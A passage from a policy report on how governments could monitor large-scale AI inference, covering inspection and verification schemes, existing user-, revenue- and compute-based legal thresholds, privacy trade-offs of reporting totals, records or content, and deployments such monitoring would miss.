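Ansari rates twenty mechanisms, none of which is a zero-knowledge proof of inference. The closest is a cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, which Ansari rates as requiring research and development. Ansari also cites the view that zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation to be practical for large training runs. Kimpson and colleagues' paper on hidden computation cites a 2026 finding that a dishonest operator could pass a proof of inference with little effort. Proofs of inference are therefore unlikely to support a reporting scheme soon.

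### Verification between states

Governments that agree to limit AI would have to check each other's compliance, but neither side could order the other's companies to disclose their records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out how they might do it, drawing on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. The paper covers rules on deployment as well as training. For example, states might agree that companies may deploy a powerful model widely only after testing it for risks to international security.

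Inspectors would have two tasks. They would have to confirm that declared uses of AI chips were what the operator claimed and followed the rules, and they would have to make sure that there were no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The paper proposes six layers of verification:

1. **Security features in AI chips** would record what the chips do, for confidential analysis.
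2. **Network taps** would intercept data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
3. **Analogue sensors**, such as power meters, would measure activity from outside the chips.
4. **Whistleblower programmes** would protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. **Interviews** with staff might reveal inconsistencies.
6. **National intelligence agencies** would look for violations by their own means.

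Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. They expect that operators could get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially. The 2026 experiments tested early versions of built-in monitoring and analogue sensors, and their weakest results support this expectation. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

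One procedure in the third layer would suit deployment oversight particularly well. An operator would keep records of its work, and inspectors would re-run a random sample on a computer that both sides trust. If 1 per cent of the records were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. To check for missing records, the inspectors would then add up the computation in all the records and compare the total with an estimate, based on sensor readings, of what the data centre performed. The 5.9 per cent limit on hidden computation in the later paper that Baker co-wrote gives an idea of how precise this comparison could become.

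If inspectors re-run inference, the same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt on different hardware, so they would need a way to tell these harmless differences from a change of model. The operator would also have to store prompts and answers, which a scheme based on token totals doesn't require.

The proposal applies to parties that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The trillion-token service, with its 11,600 accelerators, would be well within its scope. A company that buys 10 billion tokens a day from that service would not, because its share of the work takes only about 116 accelerators, all of which belong to someone else. This kind of verification could therefore help check a list of the companies that run models, but not a list of the companies that buy from them.

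An authority overseeing companies in its own country has an easier task than states verifying each other's conduct, because it can demand internal records, punish false reports and send inspectors. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now. Company staff may be the authority's best source on internal deployment, because they know which agents they have assigned to research.

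## Laws that already depend on the scale of deployment

An authority can demand records and send inspectors only where a law gives it those powers, and most laws do so only for companies above some threshold. Ansari is right that the existing training-compute thresholds do not cover inference, but laws in Europe, California, South Korea and China already impose duties on companies whose AI systems have many users or that earn a lot of money. Users, customers and revenue are poor guides to how much inference a company runs. An American export rule from November 2026 does count computing power, but only when the customer is based in certain countries.

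### Reach in the European AI Act

The European Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the AI Act's threshold, as long as its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that qualify on capability. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

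Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including two criteria that concern the number of users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) quotes both. Criterion (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Commission must presume that it does once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

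Reaching 10,000 businesses satisfies only criterion (f), and the Commission must still weigh the other criteria before it designates a model. The criterion also seems to count businesses that have access to the model but don't use it. A model available to 10,000 European business customers of a cloud company might therefore meet the criterion even if it performs very little inference. Once the Commission designates a model, its provider has the same duties as the provider of a model above the training threshold.

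The Commission cannot learn from either criterion how many users a model has. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger and colleagues propose monthly reports to provide this information. They leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require these reports.

Under the proposal, whoever offers a model would report how many users sent it more than a set number of requests in a given month. The reports would cover registered users, unregistered users (counted by internet address) and API customers. The authority would add up each model's figures across all the companies that offer it. In the earlier tax example, the model provider would report the app company as one user, and the app company would report everyone who used the app. Some users would be counted twice, which the proposal treats as negligible.

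Only companies with many users would have to report. Röttger and colleagues expect the cutoff to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. They suggest treating reach as relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. They disagree with Stein and colleagues that a survey might work as well as figures from companies, because most people don't know which model they are using. The survey would also have to be large and repeated often, because a model's popularity can change from month to month. Röttger and colleagues also reject download counts and web searches as too loosely related to use.

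The proposal is the most developed plan for measuring deployment under the AI Act, but it would not rank inference workloads. It deliberately counts people rather than requests, so an engineer running a thousand agents would count once. People who only receive a model's decisions, such as those whose email it filters, would not count, however much inference the filter used.

Röttger and colleagues include models that a company offers only to its own staff, for example on its intranet. A developer with 3,000 employees might therefore have to report 3,000 users, however much inference they generated. It is less clear how far the Act itself covers internal use. Ansari cites a paper by Pistillo which concludes that the Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, a broader reading than Ord's. However, Ansari says nobody has worked out what the duties would involve when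 such a system is running.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates them. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine". It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

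The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) gives ChatGPT's reported average as 159 million monthly users over the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold. The designation is based on the company's own figures, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines to publish their user numbers at least every six months, so the Commission can also see which services are approaching the threshold.

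OpenAI had four months to comply. It has to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections and users' mental wellbeing, according to a summary from the stock-exchange operator Euronext. The Commission also gains the power to investigate how the service works, so it can learn much more about ChatGPT than its user count, but it has no routine measure of how much inference ChatGPT runs.

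The rules apply to a service, which may run several models, whereas the AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to each model separately. ChatGPT's user count also doesn't cover other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models. A chatbot comes under these rules only if it qualifies as a search engine or a platform, so a coding agent with 50 million European users might not be covered.

### User thresholds in California, South Korea and China

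California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies that produce a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. These companies must offer a free tool for detecting images, video and audio made by their system, and must mark that content as AI-generated. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't require companies to report their user numbers to the state, so each company determines for itself whether the law applies. State or local government lawyers can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day of noncompliance counts as a separate violation.

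South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses scale to decide which foreign companies need a local representative. The duty applies to AI companies with no address or office in the country that meet any one of three conditions in the Act's enforcement decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
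- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of that year

The company must tell the science ministry whom it has appointed. This gives the ministry the names of some large foreign providers and a contact for each, but the appointment doesn't show which of the conditions a company met or by how much.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with the public, such as AI companions. The draft of December 2025 required providers to assess a service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator once it had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment had to cover the number of users and how long they spent on the service. Time spent is a better guide to how much inference a service runs than the number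 of users, but a long conversation with a small model may take less compute than a single task by an agent.

These thresholds range from 100,000 monthly users in China to 45 million in the EU because each reflects a particular concern, such as emotional dependence or the spread of illegal content. A company that offers no service to the public is below all of them.

### Revenue as a trigger

Other laws use revenue to spare small companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Illinois SB 315 also has a revenue threshold.

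A company's revenue is a poor measure of how much inference it runs. At $2 per million tokens, $500 million a year would pay for about 685 billion tokens a day. A developer that ran the same volume for its own research would earn nothing from it. A company with a large advertising business could meet the revenue threshold while running hardly any inference.

SB 53 is still more useful for tracking internal deployment than the laws that count users. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it has told the office about, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary might describe what agents are doing inside the company, but the law doesn't require the company to say how many there are or how much compute they use.

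### American attempts to count hardware

Executive Order 14110 went further than these laws by requiring reports on hardware. Any organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and computing power to the government. Under the order's interim definition, a cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second "for training AI".

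If each accelerator can perform 10^15 operations a second, a cluster would need 100,000 of them to meet the last condition. The reports might not have shown how much of a cloud company's cluster each tenant was using.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule to put the order into practice. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on large training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months. It kept the order's threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations a second but raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never became final.

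The Commerce Department had also proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud companies in January 2024. American providers would have had to verify who their foreign customers were, keep records, and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Industry and privacy groups objected. The proposal rested partly on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so revoking Biden's order did not remove its whole basis, but in late 2026 it was still only a proposal.

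Even if the rule had taken effect, a foreign company could have rented 50,000 accelerators for inference without appearing in any routine report. The cloud company would have had the customer's name on file, but an official would have needed a reason to look there.

### The 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force a rule with a trigger much closer to the size of a workload. American export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could often rent the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing this workaround.

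National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that already has the chips may also need a licence if it starts using them for such a customer.

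TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. For a group of identical accelerators:

TPP = accelerators × trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An accelerator that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. About 750 of these accelerators are therefore enough to trigger the rule, compared with 100,000 for the cluster reports under Biden's order. They could process about 65 billion tokens a day with the model from the earlier example. The rule covers customers far smaller than the largest AI companies.

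The trigger also addresses some problems of attribution. It covers access through intermediaries and depends on who the ultimate parent is, so a company can't avoid it by renting through a reseller or a foreign subsidiary. Capacity at "linked" data centres, which share computing resources or workloads, is counted together. A customer might still be able to avoid the trigger by renting 700 accelerators at each of several unconnected sites, since inference divides easily into independent parts.

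Access to computing power triggers the licence requirement, whether the customer uses the chips for training or inference. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, are an exception. But companies must report their use of the exception to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), so the government still learns of some workloads that need no licence.

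Most of the information stays with companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from the listed countries. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of these checks, but it learns about a particular customer mainly when somebody applies for a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the trigger have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

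The rule's legal basis is open to doubt. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress to regulate remote access.

The House of Representatives passed that bill on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported in late November that only the House had passed it. The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, criticises the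 Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

Three other bills on chips were closer to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said the bills would include tagging exported chips to show which country the chips go to. That could help an authority find hardware abroad, but a chip's location doesn't show who is renting it or what it is running.

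### One internal workload under each law

The table shows what each measure could reveal about a company that runs a great deal of inference but has no public AI product.

| Measure | Trigger | Duty | Who learns what | Would it reveal the internal workload? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 business users (for one criterion); number of end-users | Systemic-risk duties, if the Commission designates the model | The Commission, if it obtains user numbers | No |
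| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks | The public and the Commission learn user numbers | No |
| California SB 942 | Over 1 million monthly users | Detection tool and content marking | No routine report | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 1 million daily users, or either revenue level | Appoint a local representative | The ministry learns who represents the company | No |
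| China's rules on human-like AI | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users (2025 draft) | Safety assessment | The provincial regulator learns about users and their time on the service | No |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 training operations and over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and risk summaries | The state learns of risks from internal use | Possibly its existence, but not its size |
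| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Cluster of 10^20 operations a second | Report the cluster | The government learns its location and capacity | Only the capacity |
| Customer-identification rule (never final) | Any foreign customer of an American cloud company | Verify identity and keep records | The cloud company learns who the customer is | Only in the cloud company's files |
| BIS remote-access rule | Over 12 million TPP for companies from listed countries | Obtain a licence | BIS learns about the access when someone applies | Only for those companies |

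Suppose a trading firm in Paris has 2,000 employees and runs an open-weight model on 11,600 accelerators rented from a data centre in Norway. Its agents process 1 trillion tokens a day looking for patterns in financial markets. Nobody outside the firm uses the system.

The firm has too few users to meet any of the user thresholds, and it has no public service for them to apply to. SB 53 doesn't apply because the firm hasn't trained a frontier model, however much it earns from trading. The cluster rule would not have applied either, because the firm's accelerators can perform at most 1.16 × 10^19 operations a second combined, less than an eighth of the rule's threshold. Under the plan from Röttger and colleagues, the firm might have to report 2,000 users, but no one could infer from that figure that it handles a trillion tokens a day.

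The accelerators have a combined TPP of about 186 million, more than 15 times the trigger in the new export rule. With a parent company in Paris, the firm can run this workload without a licence. If the parent were in Shanghai, the data centre would need a licence to keep serving the firm, and BIS would learn about the arrangement from the application.

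## The privacy objection

A law that revealed the Paris trading firm's use of a trillion tokens a day would also reveal something about organisations with better reasons to keep their use of AI private. How much it revealed would depend on which data the authority collected. The authority could collect totals, meaning the number of tokens each customer uses in a day or a year. It could collect records of individual requests, which give the time, account, model and number of tokens but not the text. Or it could collect content, meaning the prompts and answers themselves.

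### A newspaper, a hospital group and an opposition party

Suppose providers must report every customer that uses 10 billion tokens or more in a day, and three organisations reach that level:

- A newspaper normally uses 500 million tokens a day. A source gives it 10 million documents of about 5,000 tokens each, and a model reads them all in five days, which adds 10 billion tokens a day.
- A hospital group uses AI agents to read records and draft notes for 100,000 appointments a day, at 100,000 tokens each.
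- An opposition party has a model write individually to 5 million voters in the last ten days before an election. With research and redrafting, each letter takes 20,000 tokens.

| | Daily totals | Records of requests | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | It has probably obtained a lot of documents | Which journalists are working on them, if each has an account | The documents, and perhaps clues to the source |
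| Hospital group | Roughly how busy it is | Which clinic sent a request during a known patient's appointment | Medical records |
| Opposition party | When its campaign intensifies | Which regional offices are most active | Its strategy and what it knows about voters |

Totals pose little risk to the hospital group but considerable risk to the newspaper. If the documents came from a ministry, officials there could learn of the leak before the newspaper published anything.

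### Making totals less revealing

Averaging over a year would protect the newspaper. Its annual use would rise from about 183 billion tokens to 233 billion, or an average of 640 million a day, far below the threshold. But an annual figure would hide a developer that ran a huge number of agents on its own research for a week. An authority could ask for daily peaks from companies that run models and only annual totals for their customers, but it would then miss a customer that ran a short burst of agents on someone else's model.

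Raising the threshold to 1 trillion tokens a day would keep all three organisations out of the reports, even if providers had to report customers at a fifth of that level to catch those who split their work among providers. But the authority would then learn nothing about most customers using between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens a day.

Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing for this reason. They argue that checking the identities of only direct buyers of large amounts of compute would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers. They also acknowledge the worry that a threshold that is high today could eventually cover much of the industry. If the newspaper's ordinary use grew tenfold each year, it would pass 10 billion tokens a day during the second year and 1 trillion during the fourth. The authority would have to keep raising the threshold to preserve the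 privacy protection.

Reporting could also expose companies' secrets. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding reports on training compute would be a "uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". Even an employee who left the regulator for a competing company could take valuable knowledge along. A leak might show rivals how much they would need to invest to catch up, and so speed up the race that the reporting was supposed to make safer. Reports on inference raise the same concern, particularly those covering a developer's internal use, which could show how heavily it relies on agents to build its next model.

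Some combinations of totals reveal more than each figure does separately. If an authority has both the tokens and the operations for one model, anyone who sees the two figures can estimate the model's size:

active parameters ≈ FLOP / (2 × tokens)

A provider that reports both its FLOP and its token count also reveals roughly how many active parameters its model has, because processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A service that performs 2 × 10^23 FLOP to process 1 trillion tokens, for example, has a model with about 100 billion active parameters, a number that many developers keep secret. Attention and caching make the estimate less exact, but it would still be useful to a competitor. Reporting only FLOP would avoid this, but the authority would have to trust the provider's conversion from tokens to FLOP.

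Reporting in bands would make a leak less damaging. A provider might report that a customer uses between 1 and 3 trillion tokens a day. At $2 per million tokens, a rival could infer only that the customer spends between $2 million and $6 million a day. But the authority could no longer rank companies within a band, and a developer could double its internal use from 1.2 to 2.4 trillion tokens a day without its reports changing. Bands also would not protect the newspaper, because its secret is that it crossed the threshold at all.

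### Who should hold the data

Bands and averages don't fully answer the opposition party's objection that its opponents control the government. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) lists three questions about any scheme for checking how companies use chips: who the verifiers would be and why anyone should trust them, how they would keep the information secure, and whether exposing it to the government would violate personal privacy or companies' proprietary interests. The article is about training, but these questions are harder for deployment because the information may concern a developer's customers as well as the developer.

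One answer is to have an independent body, such as a national statistics office, hold the totals. It could publish the number of large workloads in each industry and give ministers a company's name only when the law allowed it. Regulators would then have to wait for names, and spies would still have a single place to attack. A future government could also change the law, but it would have to do so openly.

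A promise to use the data for only one purpose is weaker protection. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications, and they also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act*, agencies can keep this material for up to five years and search it. Until 2024, the FBI could search it for purely criminal investigations. Congress then banned such searches, but the foundation says the ban has had little practical effect because the FBI can usually describe a search as also having a foreign intelligence purpose.

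Deleting the totals after a year or two would limit what a later government could learn about its opponents. It would also prevent the authority from studying long-term growth or reopening an old case when evidence of evasion emerged. The authority could instead keep older figures by industry and delete the names.

### What the Commerce Department heard

An authority also needs names to go with the totals, and the US Commerce Department's customer-identification proposal of January 2024 prompted the most direct argument so far about collecting them. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), cloud companies would have had to report the names, addresses, sources of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses of certain foreign customers.

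Civil-liberties groups objected to the data collection itself. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers from using American infrastructure but opposed the reporting of subscriber information. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* argues that cloud companies holding large amounts of personal data would face government demands for that data and attacks by hackers.

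Trade associations also raised concerns about privacy, cost and competition. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, doubted that the identity checks would work and thought the department might be exceeding its authority from Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such checks expensive, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective against large-scale abuse. The infrastructure companies behind i2Coalition expressed "grave concerns" and asked the department to reconsider.

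Much of this opposition concerned how many companies and customers the proposal covered. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal extended to services such as domain-name resolution, which have little to do with AI. A scheme for a few hundred very large AI customers would avoid most of the cost to small businesses. BSA, a software trade association, was willing to accept identity checks that focused on the most capable models. A narrow scheme would not remove the Global Network Initiative's concern, but most of the data collected would describe companies rather than people.

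i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) suggests letting cloud companies rely on their customers' own statements about the AI models they train. This would spare them from examining a customer's work, but the authority would no longer have independent evidence about it.

### Records of individual requests

Records without any text can still identify people. If each journalist has an account, the times and sizes of requests show who worked on the leaked documents and how late they stayed. In the hospital group, someone who knows when a patient had an appointment could work out which clinic the patient attended.

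These records also make it possible to search for people who aren't yet under suspicion. In a "reverse search", investigators start with a place or a search term instead of a suspect and ask a company for everyone who matches. Stanford CIS's *The SCA Requires a Warrant for AI Users’ Prompts and Models’ Responses* (2026) cites the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects the practice to spread to chatbots because they hold so much evidence about their users. Officials investigating the leak could find the newspaper without reading any prompts, by asking for every account whose use rose at least tenfold in the following week.

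Providers already keep some of this data. OpenAI, for instance, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days. Business customers can sometimes arrange for a provider to store nothing after it answers a request, but a rule requiring providers to keep request records for an authority would override that arrangement.

Deleting chat logs quickly helps protect privacy, but a court can suspend deletion. In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The obligation to preserve new logs ended that September.

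Deleting records quickly also makes totals harder to audit. If a provider keeps records for only 30 days, an inspector who visits once a year can check only about a twelfth of the year's total. More frequent visits would help, and the inspector could check a sample on the provider's premises without taking a copy.

### The content of requests

Most fears about workload monitoring concern content. Sastry and colleagues write that naive attempts to find out what customers use computing for could be "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. Caputo concedes that tracking inference would be more intrusive than tracking training, and sees keeping regulatory burdens away from users as one of the virtues of training rules. Ansari similarly distinguishes monitoring a training run from monitoring each query, which directly affects the person who wrote it.

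An authority can rank workloads without direct access to customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues would estimate a customer's compute from billing and technical data that isn't confidential. Anything more detailed would require that access. Cloud customers can also hold their own encryption keys or use secure hardware that keeps the provider out.

But some reasons for listing the largest workloads, such as noticing dangerous uses, require knowing what people are doing. Privacy-preserving usage analysis tries to find this out without showing anyone the conversations. In Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, a model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and analysts see a group only if it includes enough different users. Analysts might learn that many people use Claude to debug websites, but not who those people are.

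Published aggregates protect privacy by leaving out the names that deployment oversight needs. If each category must contain at least 1,000 customers, the hospital group's work can appear only in combination with that of many others. An analysis of the hospital group alone would reveal what it does, even if the analysis hid individual patients. Aggregates can therefore help an authority understand how people use AI in general, but not who runs the largest workloads. The provider's software also has to process the conversations first, so the results would omit customers who don't allow any storage or analysis.

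### Legal limits in the United States and Europe

American law protects totals much less than content. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches generally does not cover information people have given to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes an important limit that the Supreme Court set in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone-location records without a warrant, and the Court held that the Fourth Amendment still protected those records. A company's token total resembles an ordinary business record, but months of one person's requests might reveal as much as location records.

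Lu concludes that the government could probably require compute providers to report objective figures, such as the processing power a customer used. A duty to search customers' data would be harder to defend legally. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find but doesn't require them to look for it. Several appeals courts have relied on this distinction in ruling that a company that chooses to search is not acting for the government. If a law made compute providers search customers' data for dangerous uses, the Fourth Amendment would probably apply to those searches.

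Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would probably violate the First Amendment by compelling speech, since courts have treated code as expression. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 Apple fought an FBI demand to help unlock a suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court could rule, so the question remained open.

The Stored Communications Act also limits what companies may give the government, requiring a warrant for some data and a court order or subpoena for other data, according to Portland State University's *Privacy Law*. Stanford CIS argues that the government needs a warrant for prompts and answers. The constitutional position may have changed since Lu wrote, because the Supreme Court has ruled on digital searches again. Justice Kagan wrote for a majority of five, according to CyberWire's *Caveat* (2026),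 a podcast on privacy and surveillance law that covered the decision in July.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people rather than companies, so it would rarely apply to a large company's total, but it would apply to request records that someone could link to a journalist or patient. Governments can require companies to process such data, but any law that does so must be proportionate, and the companies may collect only what the stated purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary. Health data and political opinions have extra protection, which would matter to the hospital group and the party.

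As a precedent for using compute providers as intermediaries, Heim and colleagues cite laws that make communications companies retain customer data. But the EU's Court of Justice struck down one such law, an EU directive, in 2014. The directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. It excluded the content of messages, but it covered practically everyone, whether or not they had any connection to serious crime. The same criticism would apply to a duty to keep records of every AI request, but not to a report of 200 company totals.

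### The comparison with bank reporting

The Institute for Law & AI cites American bank reporting as a precedent for requiring AI companies to report misuse. Banks file two main kinds of report, an automatic one for cash transactions above $10,000 and another for activity they find suspicious, such as a series of payments with no apparent business purpose.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and nearly 21 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 fiscal year. How useful these reports are is hard to say. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, investigators followed up with the typical participating bank on about 4 per cent of its suspicious activity reports. That figure understates the reports' use, because investigators can also search them without contacting the bank.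 The banks also had an interest in showing that much of the reporting was wasted.

Deployment oversight most resembles the automatic cash reports, because a numerical threshold triggers both, but it would be far smaller. If 50 providers each reported 100 customers every month, the authority would receive 60,000 entries a year, about 1.3 per cent of the number of suspicious activity reports. A list of that size would be much easier to use and protect.

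The cash reporting threshold stayed at $10,000 for more than fifty years while inflation reduced its value by more than 80 per cent, so banks had to report many more ordinary customers. A token threshold that nobody updated would also come to cover more ordinary customers, and it would do so faster.

The comparison works less well for reports of suspicious use. A bank can notice odd patterns in payment amounts and recipients, but an AI provider usually has to read the text to tell a security researcher from a criminal. Banks also face penalties for failing to report, which encourages them to file when in doubt. AI companies under a similar duty might report the newspaper for handling secret documents, or the party for contacting millions of voters. A reporting rule based only on size would avoid these judgements.

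### Which kinds of monitoring survive

The privacy objection does not rule out reporting totals for the largest workloads if the threshold stays high and an independent body holds the names. Companies that run models could report their daily peaks, which are worth knowing because these companies can suddenly increase their internal use. Customers' annual totals, reported in bands, would be enough to identify the largest customers without exposing organisations like the newspaper because of a few busy days. These protections would make the list less detailed, but an authority could still use it to decide which companies to question first.

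The privacy objection rules out routine reporting of individual requests. Such reports would expose far more about people than totals would, and the authority can rank companies without them. Inspectors could still check a total by examining a small sample of requests at the provider, under rules that prevented them from using the records for anything else.

The case against routine access to content is stronger still. An authority with evidence of a serious crime might need to read particular prompts, but it could seek a warrant for those without monitoring every large customer. Ruling out routine access would limit Caputo's proposal, under which regulators would investigate unusually large spending on inference. They could ask the customer what the computing was for, but without other evidence of wrongdoing, they would often have to accept the answer.

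## Deployments that monitoring would miss

Raising the threshold to protect organisations like the newspaper also removes other deployments from the list, and some would be missing at any threshold. Sastry and colleagues gave this problem as their first reason for wanting governments to regulate how companies develop AI as well as how they deploy it. A single copy of a model needs so little hardware that an authority would struggle to find every computer running one. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and thieves could steal the parameters of other models. Sastry and colleagues expect the thieves to include criminals and hostile states, which are hard to monitor and have less to fear from legal penalties.

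### What it takes to run one copy

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a very large open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The chipmaker AMD says the model fits on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips. A user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on two servers with 16 NVIDIA chips in total. In July 2026 the cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 older H100s, at a price of $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year.

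AMD and Hyperstack sell or rent out this hardware, so they have an interest in making the job look easy. Serving many people also takes more than one running copy of the model. Northflank, another cloud company, notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for production use. But a small company could afford any of these setups.

Thirty-two accelerators running the model from the earlier example, which has 100 billion active parameters, could process about 2.8 billion tokens a day. A group could therefore run three copies of this setup and stay below a reporting threshold of 10 billion tokens a day.

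Smaller models can run on a home computer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025, using data through August of that year, that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

An authority couldn't count inference on home computers, but the amount it would miss may be modest. Suppose a million people each process 100,000 tokens a day with a 30-billion-parameter model. Together they would use 6 × 10^21 FLOP a day, or 3 per cent of the compute used by the service that processes a trillion tokens a day.

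### The share of use that goes to open-weight models

The best public figures on open-weight models come from OpenRouter, a reseller that passes developers' requests to many competing models. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz) reports that open-weight models had 69.1 per cent of the tokens in a 2026 snapshot, excluding unnamed models. Their share was about a third in late 2025, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) attributes much of the recent growth to Chinese models, which went from a small fraction of use in March to more than half by July.

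OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they chose a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. Tunguz says open models still account for only a fraction of all inference. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025) analysed just over 100 trillion tokens, roughly what Google's products processed in a day in May 2026.

These figures are also weak evidence of how much inference an authority would miss. When a developer uses Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a company hosts the model, counts the tokens and sends a bill, just as it would for a closed model. The authority could get the totals from that company or from OpenRouter. Moonshot might have no record of this use, which is a problem for calculating each model's total but not for identifying who runs the largest workloads.

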